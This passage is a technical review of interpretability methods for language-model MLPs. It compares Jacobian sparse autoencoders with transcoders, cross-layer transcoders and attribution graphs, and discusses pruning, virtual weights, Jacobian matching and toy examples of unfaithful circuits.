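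Training penalizes a CLT's active latents, not its connections, so the full graph is dense and can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph afterwards, keeping the nodes and edges that most influence the output. *Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* describes the exception, in which a learned mask limits the connections during training.

To measure influence, they take the absolute values of the edges into each node and rescale them to add up to one. They then multiply these shares along every path to the output and add up the results. Suppose a latent supplies half the input to a second latent, which supplies 40% of the input to the output. If the first latent also supplies 10% directly, its influence is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.3. With A as the table of shares, the influence of every node on every other is

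A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

Pruning removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by about 20%. A pruned graph still often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, or roughly a hundred edges per node. In a JSAE, an output latent has at most 32 inputs on a token before any pruning. However, these connections cover only one MLP at one position, while the graph's edges reach across layers and tokens.

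Ameisen and colleagues also group similar latents by hand into "supernodes", so their graphs are readable partly because a person chose which distinctions to ignore. For example, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" as the acronym NDAG, and three latents respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. The researchers group these three together because only the word's first letter matters for this prompt. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed.

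Virtual weights should make it possible to describe connections across all text rather than on single prompts, but interference is an obstacle. Millions of latents share the residual stream, so their directions overlap. If the directions were random vectors of length 1 in 1,000 dimensions, a typical virtual weight would be about 0.03, but the largest of ten million would be about 0.17. A large weight that arises by chance has no effect if its two latents are never active together. For one latent that promotes names of games, Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the largest virtual weights came from latents with no clear relation to games.

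They reduce the problem by multiplying each virtual weight by the earlier latent's average value when the later one is active, with tokens where the later latent is stronger counting more in the average. A large weight between latents that never occur together becomes zero, and many more of the game latent's top connections made sense after this change. But a weight of 0.01 becomes 0.2 if the earlier latent always has a value of 20 when the later one is active, so the ranking may mostly reflect which latents occur together. Like the Jacobian penalty, this adjustment misses latents that switch others off completely.

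Interference is less of a problem in a narrow domain. When Ameisen and colleagues kept only the latents active on two-digit addition, most of the virtual weights made sense. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) applies the idea to vision transformers, reading circuits of concepts directly from a CLT's weights without first collecting attributions over a dataset.

### Through an MLP or between MLPs

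A JSAE's connections run through an MLP, from features of its input to features of its output, while a transcoder's connections run between MLPs, along the residual stream. In the earlier example of a river bank, a JSAE would have one input latent for the word "bank" and another for the passage about rivers, each connected through the MLP to the output latent. A transcoder could represent the whole step with one latent. Its encoder would respond to both features, and a negative offset would keep the latent at zero unless both were present. The latent's connections would lead back to whatever wrote "bank" and the river context into the stream.

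Farnik and colleagues describe a transcoder latent as evidence that "there is computation in the MLP related to [concept]". They say a JSAE shows which few input features produced an output feature. This contrast is accurate for a single transcoder latent viewed in isolation, but it understates what a graph of them shows. The edges into a latent also show what it was computed from, in terms of earlier latents instead of features of the MLP's input.

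In Haiku's circuit for adding 36 and 59, latents for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a latent for the combination "6 + 9", which feeds latents for sums ending in 5. Suppressing the latents for the final 6 made the model answer 98 instead of 95. None of the published JSAE pairs demonstrates this kind of combination.

The two kinds of dictionary could also work together. If a transcoder with encoder E_t and decoder D_t replaced the MLP between two SAEs, the Jacobian between their active latents would be

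J = (E_y D_t) · diag(1 if active, 0 if not) · (E_t D_x).

The JSAE's closed form for the Jacobian J could also be written with transcoder latents in place of neurons. Each entry would then be a sum over the few active transcoder latents instead of 2,048 neurons, so a reader could name the intermediate step as well as the input. However, J would describe the transcoder rather than the MLP, and Shabalin and Piotrowski find that the two often have different derivatives.

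Skip transcoders move some of the MLP's work from the latents to the connections. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, add a direct linear route from input to output:

ŷ = Dz + Sx + c,

where S is a learned matrix. This lowered the reconstruction error without making the latents harder to interpret. The researchers expected skip transcoders to help with finding circuits, but did not test this.

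Tracing remains linear because S is the same for every token. If one such layer lies between two latents, and S already includes the frozen normalization, the virtual weight becomes e_i · (I + S)d_j. But the computation done by S no longer appears as a node in the graph. If an MLP were exactly linear, S could reproduce it alone, and the graph would have no latents for that layer. A JSAE would still show which input features the MLP turned into which output features. This could be an advantage of JSAEs, since the map between their latents is mostly linear when one input changes at a time.

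### Can JSAEs form a chain?

JSAEs cover only one layer at a time, which Farnik and colleagues list as a limitation. Suppose we trained a JSAE pair at every layer of Pythia-410m. The output latents of one MLP would write to the residual stream, and the input latents of a later MLP would read from it after normalization. If we froze the normalization, each connection between these latents would be a fixed virtual weight, the product of a decoder direction and an encoder direction, as it is between transcoders. A path through the model would alternate between Jacobian entries and virtual weights, and the training makes only the Jacobian entries sparse.

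Virtual weights between layers would greatly outnumber Jacobian entries. With 24 layers and 32 active latents in each dictionary, each token has 24 × 1,024, or about 25,000, Jacobian entries. There are 276 ways to pair an earlier layer with a later one, which gives about 283,000 virtual weights. The Jacobian penalty would therefore cover only 8% of the possible connections, even without counting those that attention makes between tokens. One could also penalize the virtual weights between active latents, which are easier to compute than the Jacobian, but this would require training the dictionaries at all layers together.

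A complete circuit would also need nodes for the token embeddings and the reconstruction errors, and a way to handle attention. Ameisen and colleagues' solutions to these problems would mostly work here too. However, contributions would no longer add up to the output. For example, a GELU neuron with an input of 1 has an output of 0.84 and a slope of 1.08, so multiplying input by slope overstates its output by more than a quarter. The discrepancies may be small for JSAE latents, but they could build up along a path.

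Fixed weights between layers can also be used to interpret ordinary SAE latents. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compare the latents' directions with the model's token embeddings, its output weights and the next attention layer's weights. They then switched off latents whose weights pointed to a coherent group of output tokens. In 88 to 100% of cases, depending on the model and layer, this changed the score of the latent's top token more than switching off a comparison latent did. The same weight comparison could show whether the output latent in the JSAE's contraction pair promotes "'t", without running the model on any text. None of these comparisons passes through an MLP, so a JSAE or a transcoder has to supply that step.

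The main differences are these:

| | JSAE | Transcoders and attribution graphs |
|---|---|---|
| What training makes sparse | the latents before and after an MLP, and the Jacobian between them | the latents that replace the MLP's neurons |
| Where the MLP's non-linearity sits | along the connections | inside each latent |
| Whether connections are exact | slopes of the original MLP, approximate for larger changes | exact in the substitute model once attention and normalization are frozen |
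| Whether they depend on the token | yes | the direct weight is fixed, but the contribution varies with the latent's value and with attention |
| Scale reached | Pythia-410m, one MLP at a time | models with 27 billion parameters for ordinary transcoders, and Claude 3.5 Haiku for a CLT with 30 million latents |

The most important trade-off is in the exactness row. A JSAE differentiates the model's own MLP but describes it only approximately, while an attribution graph exactly describes a substitute that may work differently. The difference in scale is partly due to resources. Training a JSAE pair takes little more compute than training two SAEs, and the method is not inherently limited to models as small as Pythia-410m.

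### The dispute over comparability

Farnik and colleagues argue that JSAEs and transcoders are used to answer fundamentally different questions. They do not think a meaningful numerical comparison is possible, at least without much more general methods for automatically judging explanations of MLP circuits. Balagansky disagreed in a comment under Farnik's post, writing that both methods are meant to find interpretable circuits, so it would be useful to see how the circuits differ.

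Farnik and colleagues are right that counting connections would be meaningless, because ten connections through one MLP and ten edges between distant layers don't explain the same thing. But Balagansky's request seems reasonable, because both methods make predictions about the same MLP. One could remove a feature's direction from the MLP's input and use each method to predict how the output will change. The JSAE would multiply the change in its input latents by the Jacobian and decode the result, and the transcoder would recompute its latents. One could then check both predictions against the original MLP's output, without having to judge an explanation. To make the test fair, one could give both methods the same number of active latents and vary how many connections the JSAE may use.

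*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also treats the methods as comparable in principle. The survey grades results from SAEs, transcoders and other methods on a single scale that runs from showing that a feature is present to explaining the network's computation. Claims near the top of the scale require changing the feature and measuring the effect on behaviour.

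As of late 2026, there appears to be no direct comparison of JSAEs with transcoders. Fillingham and colleagues left transcoders out of their benchmark. The available evidence comes from comparing transcoders with ordinary SAEs, in some cases at layer 15 of Pythia-410m, where Farnik and colleagues ran their main tests. At that layer, Dunefsky and colleagues tried to interpret 50 random transcoder latents and 50 random latents from an SAE on the MLP's input, without knowing which were which. They judged 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents interpretable, a difference well within chance.

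In the same paper, transcoders matched or beat SAEs trained on the MLP's output at preserving the model's predictions for a given number of active latents. However, the researchers tuned the learning rate only for transcoders, which may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose later found transcoder latents significantly more interpretable than SAE latents from the same model and data. Since JSAE latents score about the same as ordinary SAE latents, transcoder latents may also be easier to describe than JSAE latents, but these scores don't measure which method finds better connections between latents.

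*Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares a transcoder with an SAE on a model in which each MLP's output is, by design, a sum of a few known vectors, one per active neuron. The transcoder reconstructed the output with 3.8 times less error than the SAE, and its decoder directions were on average 53% closer to the true vectors by cosine similarity. The test favours transcoders, because the MLP already has the form that a transcoder tries to learn. The model would still be a good test for a JSAE, because the paths from the MLP's inputs to its outputs pass through only a few active neurons, and one could check whether the JSAE's connections follow them.

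## Whether a sparse explanation matches the model's own mechanism

A transcoder can predict an MLP's output accurately but compute it differently from the MLP. An explanation is mechanistically faithful if it reaches the same outputs as the original model by the same steps. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the problem to sorting. Many algorithms turn the same jumbled list into the same sorted one, so the sorted list isn't enough to identify the algorithm. The mechanism matters because two mechanisms that produce the same outputs on familiar text may produce different outputs on unfamiliar text.

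A transcoder can be wrong about a model's computation because it replaces that computation, whereas an SAE only describes an activation vector, which can make it awkward for explaining a computation but not wrong about one. The transcoder has to predict the MLP's output after a single nonlinear step, which limits how much its mechanism can differ from the MLP's. Similarly, two sorting algorithms that had to agree on the contents of memory after every step would probably be the same algorithm. Even so, Olah found a very simple case in which a transcoder learns the wrong mechanism.

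### A transcoder that memorises one input

Olah's original network takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, using two ReLU neurons per number:

|xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ).

In the training data, each number is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this network with a sparsity penalty recovers the original neurons almost exactly.

Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), recur throughout the training data. When p made up 5% of the examples, the transcoder learned a latent that adds

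p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

to the output. This latent detects p and writes p. The latents for the first three numbers also rotated, so that they were inactive on p. The original network has no unit for p and handles each number separately, so the transcoder had memorised something that the network had not.

The sparsity penalty favours the memorising solution, which needs one active latent on p, over the faithful solution, which needs three. Both give the right output, so the reconstruction error doesn't favour either. Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, and found that memorisation depended on the product of the two.

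The Jacobian at p exposes the error. Suppose λ = 1 and b = 2, and consider only the first three numbers. At p, the memorising latent has the value 3 − 2 = 1, so the transcoder correctly returns (1, 1, 1). Now lower the first number to 0.9. The network returns (0.9, 1, 1), but the latent falls to 0.9 and the transcoder returns (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), provided the other latents stay off. The two Jacobians at p are

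J_MLP = [[1, 0, 0], [0, 1, 0], [0, 0, 1]] and J_T = [[1, 1, 1], [1, 1, 1], [1, 1, 1]].

The off-diagonal ones mean that each output depends on all three inputs, which is false of the network.

### Penalising the difference between Jacobians

Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, adds the squared difference between the two Jacobians to the transcoder's training loss:

‖J_MLP − J_T‖²_F = Σᵢⱼ (J_MLP − J_T)²ᵢⱼ.

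In the example, six entries are wrong by 1, so the penalty is 6.

Computing both tables in full would be very expensive for a language model. But if v is a random vector whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, then

E ‖J_MLP v − J_T v‖² = ‖J_MLP − J_T‖²_F.

The product Jv is the change in the output when the input moves a little in the direction v, and standard software can compute it without building J. In the example, let each entry of v be 1 or −1 at random. The squared difference is 12 if all three signs agree, which happens a quarter of the time, and 4 otherwise. The average is 6, the correct value. A single random vector gives a noisy estimate, but the noise averages out over many training steps.

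In the toy model, matching removed the memorising latent but left the latents for the first three numbers still slightly rotated.

Training could also satisfy the new penalty without making the explanation faithful. Olah notes a similar problem in research on adversarial attacks, where networks learn to manipulate their own gradients. A latent with large weights and a very negative offset can be barely active but have a steep slope. For example, a latent with the value ReLU(100x₁ − 99.9) and an output weight of −0.01 has a value of only 0.1 at x₁ = 1. It changes the output there by −0.001 but changes the derivative by −1. A few such latents could cancel the errors in the memorising latent's derivatives while adding almost nothing to a penalty on total activation. The latent in this example switches off once x₁ falls below 0.999, so the corrected derivative would hold only in a tiny neighbourhood.

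In the toy model, Olah used a sparsity penalty closer to a count of active latents, which penalises this trick more heavily. Olah also suggests penalising each active latent's own contribution to the Jacobian, measured by the length of its input weights times the length of its output weights. In the example, that product is 1, a thousand times the latent's effect on the output.

### Why the match should not be perfect

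Olah argues that a transcoder for a real model shouldn't reproduce the Jacobian exactly, because real models store more features than they have neurons (superposition). If an active feature is spread over ten neurons, those neurons also help represent other features. The Jacobian should then have one large singular value for the active feature and nine small ones for the other features. (A singular value measures how strongly a matrix acts along one of its independent directions.) The small values are by-products of superposition, and fitting them would fill the explanation with connections unrelated to the input.

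A small singular value may be a by-product of superposition or a weak dependence that the model uses, and the matching penalty applies equally to both. The squared error at least prioritizes the large singular values when only a few latents are active, but nobody seems to have a principled rule for how close the match should be.

### Measurements on language models

Researchers have used the Jacobian to measure the faithfulness of transcoders that weren't trained to match it. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues flattened the Jacobians of an MLP and its substitute into lists and computed their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the lists are proportional. On an 18-layer language model, transcoders scored substantially lower than mixtures of linear transforms with the same number of active units. Larger transcoders also appeared to score worse. Transcoders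 score lower than the mixtures partly because each active latent contributes only one input direction and one output direction, while an active linear transform can contribute many. A transcoder with 50 active latents therefore has a Jacobian of rank at most 50.

Shabalin and Piotrowski made the same measurement at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model. Their transcoder with 64 active latents reproduced 83% of the variance in the MLP's output, but the cosine similarity between its Jacobian and the MLP's was only 0.28. Two published transcoders for that layer scored 0.20 and 0.30. The square of the cosine is the share of the MLP Jacobian's squared size that a transcoder's Jacobian can account for after the best rescaling, which is only 4 to 9% for these three transcoders.

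Superposition and limited rank would lower even a good transcoder's scores, but they don't explain the whole gap. In the later layers of several Gemma models, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept as many of the MLP's strongest neurons as the transcoder had active latents, and these neurons matched the full Jacobian better than the transcoder did, by 0.1 to 0.2. Most of the transcoders' match came from latents that each nearly copied a single neuron. The other latents together reached a cosine of only about 0.05 at layer 22. These results cover only small changes, and the researchers did not test whether the transcoders also respond wrongly to larger interventions.

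As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a language-model transcoder trained with Jacobian matching. The July 2026 survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* still describes it as a proposed solution. Shabalin and Piotrowski instead initialized each latent in the direction of a neuron, but this raised the cosine only from 0.225 to 0.238 with 32 active latents.

The closest test of the Jacobian-matching loss itself comes from robotics. *Dynamic Sparsity* (2025) trains small networks to predict the next state of a simulated system whose true Jacobian is available. Adding the squared difference between the learned and true Jacobians to the training loss made the predictions slightly worse, while adding the absolute difference seemed to improve them. In both cases, the learned Jacobian had far fewer zeros than the true one. The test for zeros was strict, since an entry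 had to be below one millionth, which is rare in a smooth network. Still, the result suggests that matching Jacobians won't produce sparse connections by itself, even when the true connections are sparse.

### Matching a Jacobian and making one sparse

Jacobian matching and the JSAE penalty use the same derivatives for different purposes. Matching compares a substitute with the real layer and changes the substitute. A JSAE has no substitute. Its Jacobian, as Fillingham and colleagues also write it, contains the MLP's own weights:

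J = E_y J_MLP D_x,

restricted to the active latents. Training can change only the encoder E_y and the decoder D_x, the coordinates in which we view J_MLP.

A JSAE therefore can't replace the MLP with a different one, but it can represent the MLP in misleading coordinates. Suppose an MLP has two input features and two output features, and its Jacobian is [[1, 0.2], [0, 1]], so the second input has a weak effect on the first output. If the latent for the second input points along (−0.2, 1) instead of (0, 1), a tilt of 11 degrees, the contributions of its two components to the first output cancel, and the weak connection disappears from the Jacobian between latents. When the second feature occurs alone, the tilted latent reconstructs it with a squared error of about 4%. The dependence of 0.2 remains in the MLP, but it now acts through the SAE's reconstruction error, which the Jacobian between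 latents leaves out.

This example is invented, and the tilt might not be a mistake. If the model used (−0.2, 1) as a feature, the penalty would have led to the better description. We can't tell from the Jacobian which is the case, since both descriptions are correct about the MLP along their own directions. We would need other evidence about the latent, such as whether it is easier to interpret or whether changing it has a more specific effect on the model.

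A JSAE could also memorise the repeated input p. If each dictionary has a separate latent for each of the first three numbers, the Jacobian at p has three entries of 1. If each dictionary instead has one latent for p, the Jacobian has a single entry of 1, so the penalty is a third as large. That single connection would be accurate, because scaling p up does scale the output up, but it would hide that the network treats the three numbers independently. Sparsity can thus favour memorisation in both methods, but in a JSAE the mistake is confined to the dictionaries.

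The errors open to each method are roughly these:

| Possible error | Transcoder with Jacobian matching | JSAE |
|---|---|---|
| a mechanism that the MLP doesn't have | yes, where the match is loose or the input is unlike the training data | no |
| latents that don't correspond to the model's features | yes | yes |
| missing weak dependencies | yes, because few active latents can't reproduce the whole Jacobian | yes, through tilted latents and reconstruction error |
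| correct slopes but wrong predictions for large changes | yes | yes |

The first row is a real but narrow advantage for JSAEs. In Pythia-410m, the JSAE's table has only 1,024 entries per token, while the MLP's own Jacobian has about a million. The table can be faithful to the small part it covers and still leave out much of what the MLP does, and the sparsity penalty favours views in which the MLP seems to do little.

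*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the original weights but splits them into simple parts. The parts are trained to add up to the full weights, with as few as possible needed on any input. To enforce faithfulness, training requires the output to stay nearly the same when unneeded parts are removed in any combination, including combinations an adversary chooses to change the output most. This is a more demanding test than comparing slopes at one point, because the removals can be large. The paper applies the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

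### Turning several steps into one

The limit on how far a transcoder can stray weakens for a CLT, whose latents can predict the outputs of later MLPs without reading those layers' inputs. Georg Lange and colleagues show what can go wrong in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026). They built a two-layer network by hand to compute

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d),

where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. Four neurons in the first layer detect the ways in which a pair can differ, such as ReLU(a − b − 1). One neuron in the second layer adds up their outputs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it is active only when both pairs differ.

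A CLT trained on all 16 inputs reproduced both layers perfectly, but with enough sparsity pressure it had no active latents in the second layer. Its first-layer latents formed a lookup table. Four of them each activated on one of the four inputs that make the expression true, and wrote the final answer directly into the second layer's output. The graph would therefore show one step from input to answer, even though cutting the link between the two layers breaks the computation in the original network. Transcoders trained separately on each layer learned the second step.

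The shortcut gives a lower loss because a latent that is already active can write to another layer with little added penalty. The usual penalty multiplies the latent's value by the length of all its output directions joined into one vector. A latent with value 1 that writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers has a penalty of √2, or about 1.4. Two separate latents, one per layer, would have a total penalty of 2.

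The evidence from language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, Lange and colleagues found that a CLT often had over three times as many active latents in its first layer as in later ones, whereas single-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions to a CLT's predictions came from the first two layers. With single-layer transcoders, contributions built up steadily with depth.

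The two tools also produced different explanations of how Gemma completes a phrase from the MIT software licence with "sell". The single-layer transcoders had latents that responded to lists of present-tense verbs, both in the licence and in other texts. Suppressing these latents changed the prediction to "selling", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers made up. The CLT had no counterpart to these latents, and its graph looked like pure memorisation. This suggests that the CLT missed a real intermediate step. But the true circuit is unknown, and Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the single-layer transcoders may be wrong instead.

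In preliminary results from two open CLTs, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the more a latent wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron in the layer where it read, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. This is consistent with the cross-layer connections being the unfaithful part, though a feature that several layers build together might show the same pattern.

One commenter on the result wanted to see inputs on which the CLT and the network disagree, and suggested trying values other than 1 and −1. The commenter thought unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. Lange and colleagues replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions, because two methods of multiplication can agree on every pair of numbers and still be different.

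The toy network supports their reply. A table of four latents can be built with the form ReLU(±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3), one for each choice of signs. Their sum equals the second layer's output for every input between −1 and 1, not only for the 16 used in training. The two can differ on larger inputs. At a = 3, b = −3, c = 1 and d = −1, for example, the network gives 5 and the table gives 6. A one-step explanation can therefore pass a fairly broad test on new inputs and still be wrong about the steps. It would also pass Jacobian matching from the network's inputs to its answer, because two functions that are equal throughout a region have the same slopes inside it.

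Comparing the Jacobians layer by layer would reveal the shortcut. When both pairs differ, the second MLP's output has a slope of 1 with respect to each active first-layer neuron, while the CLT has no active latent at that layer, so its slope is zero. But a layer-by-layer penalty would also discourage the legitimate use of CLTs, which is to represent a feature once when several layers build it up together.

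Lange and colleagues propose separately penalizing the directions that a latent writes to each layer. A commenter who tried something similar on Qwen 3 saw little change in the distribution of active latents across layers.

### Would sparse connections help?

Nobody appears to have tested whether a penalty on connections makes CLTs more or less faithful, so what follows is inference from the toy network. The answer seems to depend on how one counts. Extend the problem to more pairs, all of which must differ, and count every connection into a latent:

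| Pairs | Two-step circuit | One-step table |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 16 |
| 3 | 18 | 48 |
| 4 | 24 | 128 |

The table needs a latent for every combination, and each latent connects to every input. A penalty on the fixed set of connections would therefore favour the real circuit, and more strongly as the problem grows. A penalty on the connections used on each input is less reliable. With two pairs, an input that makes the expression true uses six connections in the two-step circuit and four in the table. On other inputs, the trained CLT had two or three active latents, so the table would probably use more connections than the circuit.

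Which explanation is sparser also depends on which connections the mask counts. The mask in *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* doesn't count inputs from the start of the residual stream. In the toy network, that rule would count none of the table's connections, because its latents read only the original inputs, but it would count the four connections into the last neuron of the two-step circuit. In a language model, the shortcuts this rule favours should be limited to what one token can predict.

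A chain of JSAEs could not skip the second step in this way, because the connections at each layer run through that layer's real MLP. But if the layer's output SAE lacked a latent for the intermediate result, the step would still be missing from the graph, and the result would be left in the reconstruction error.
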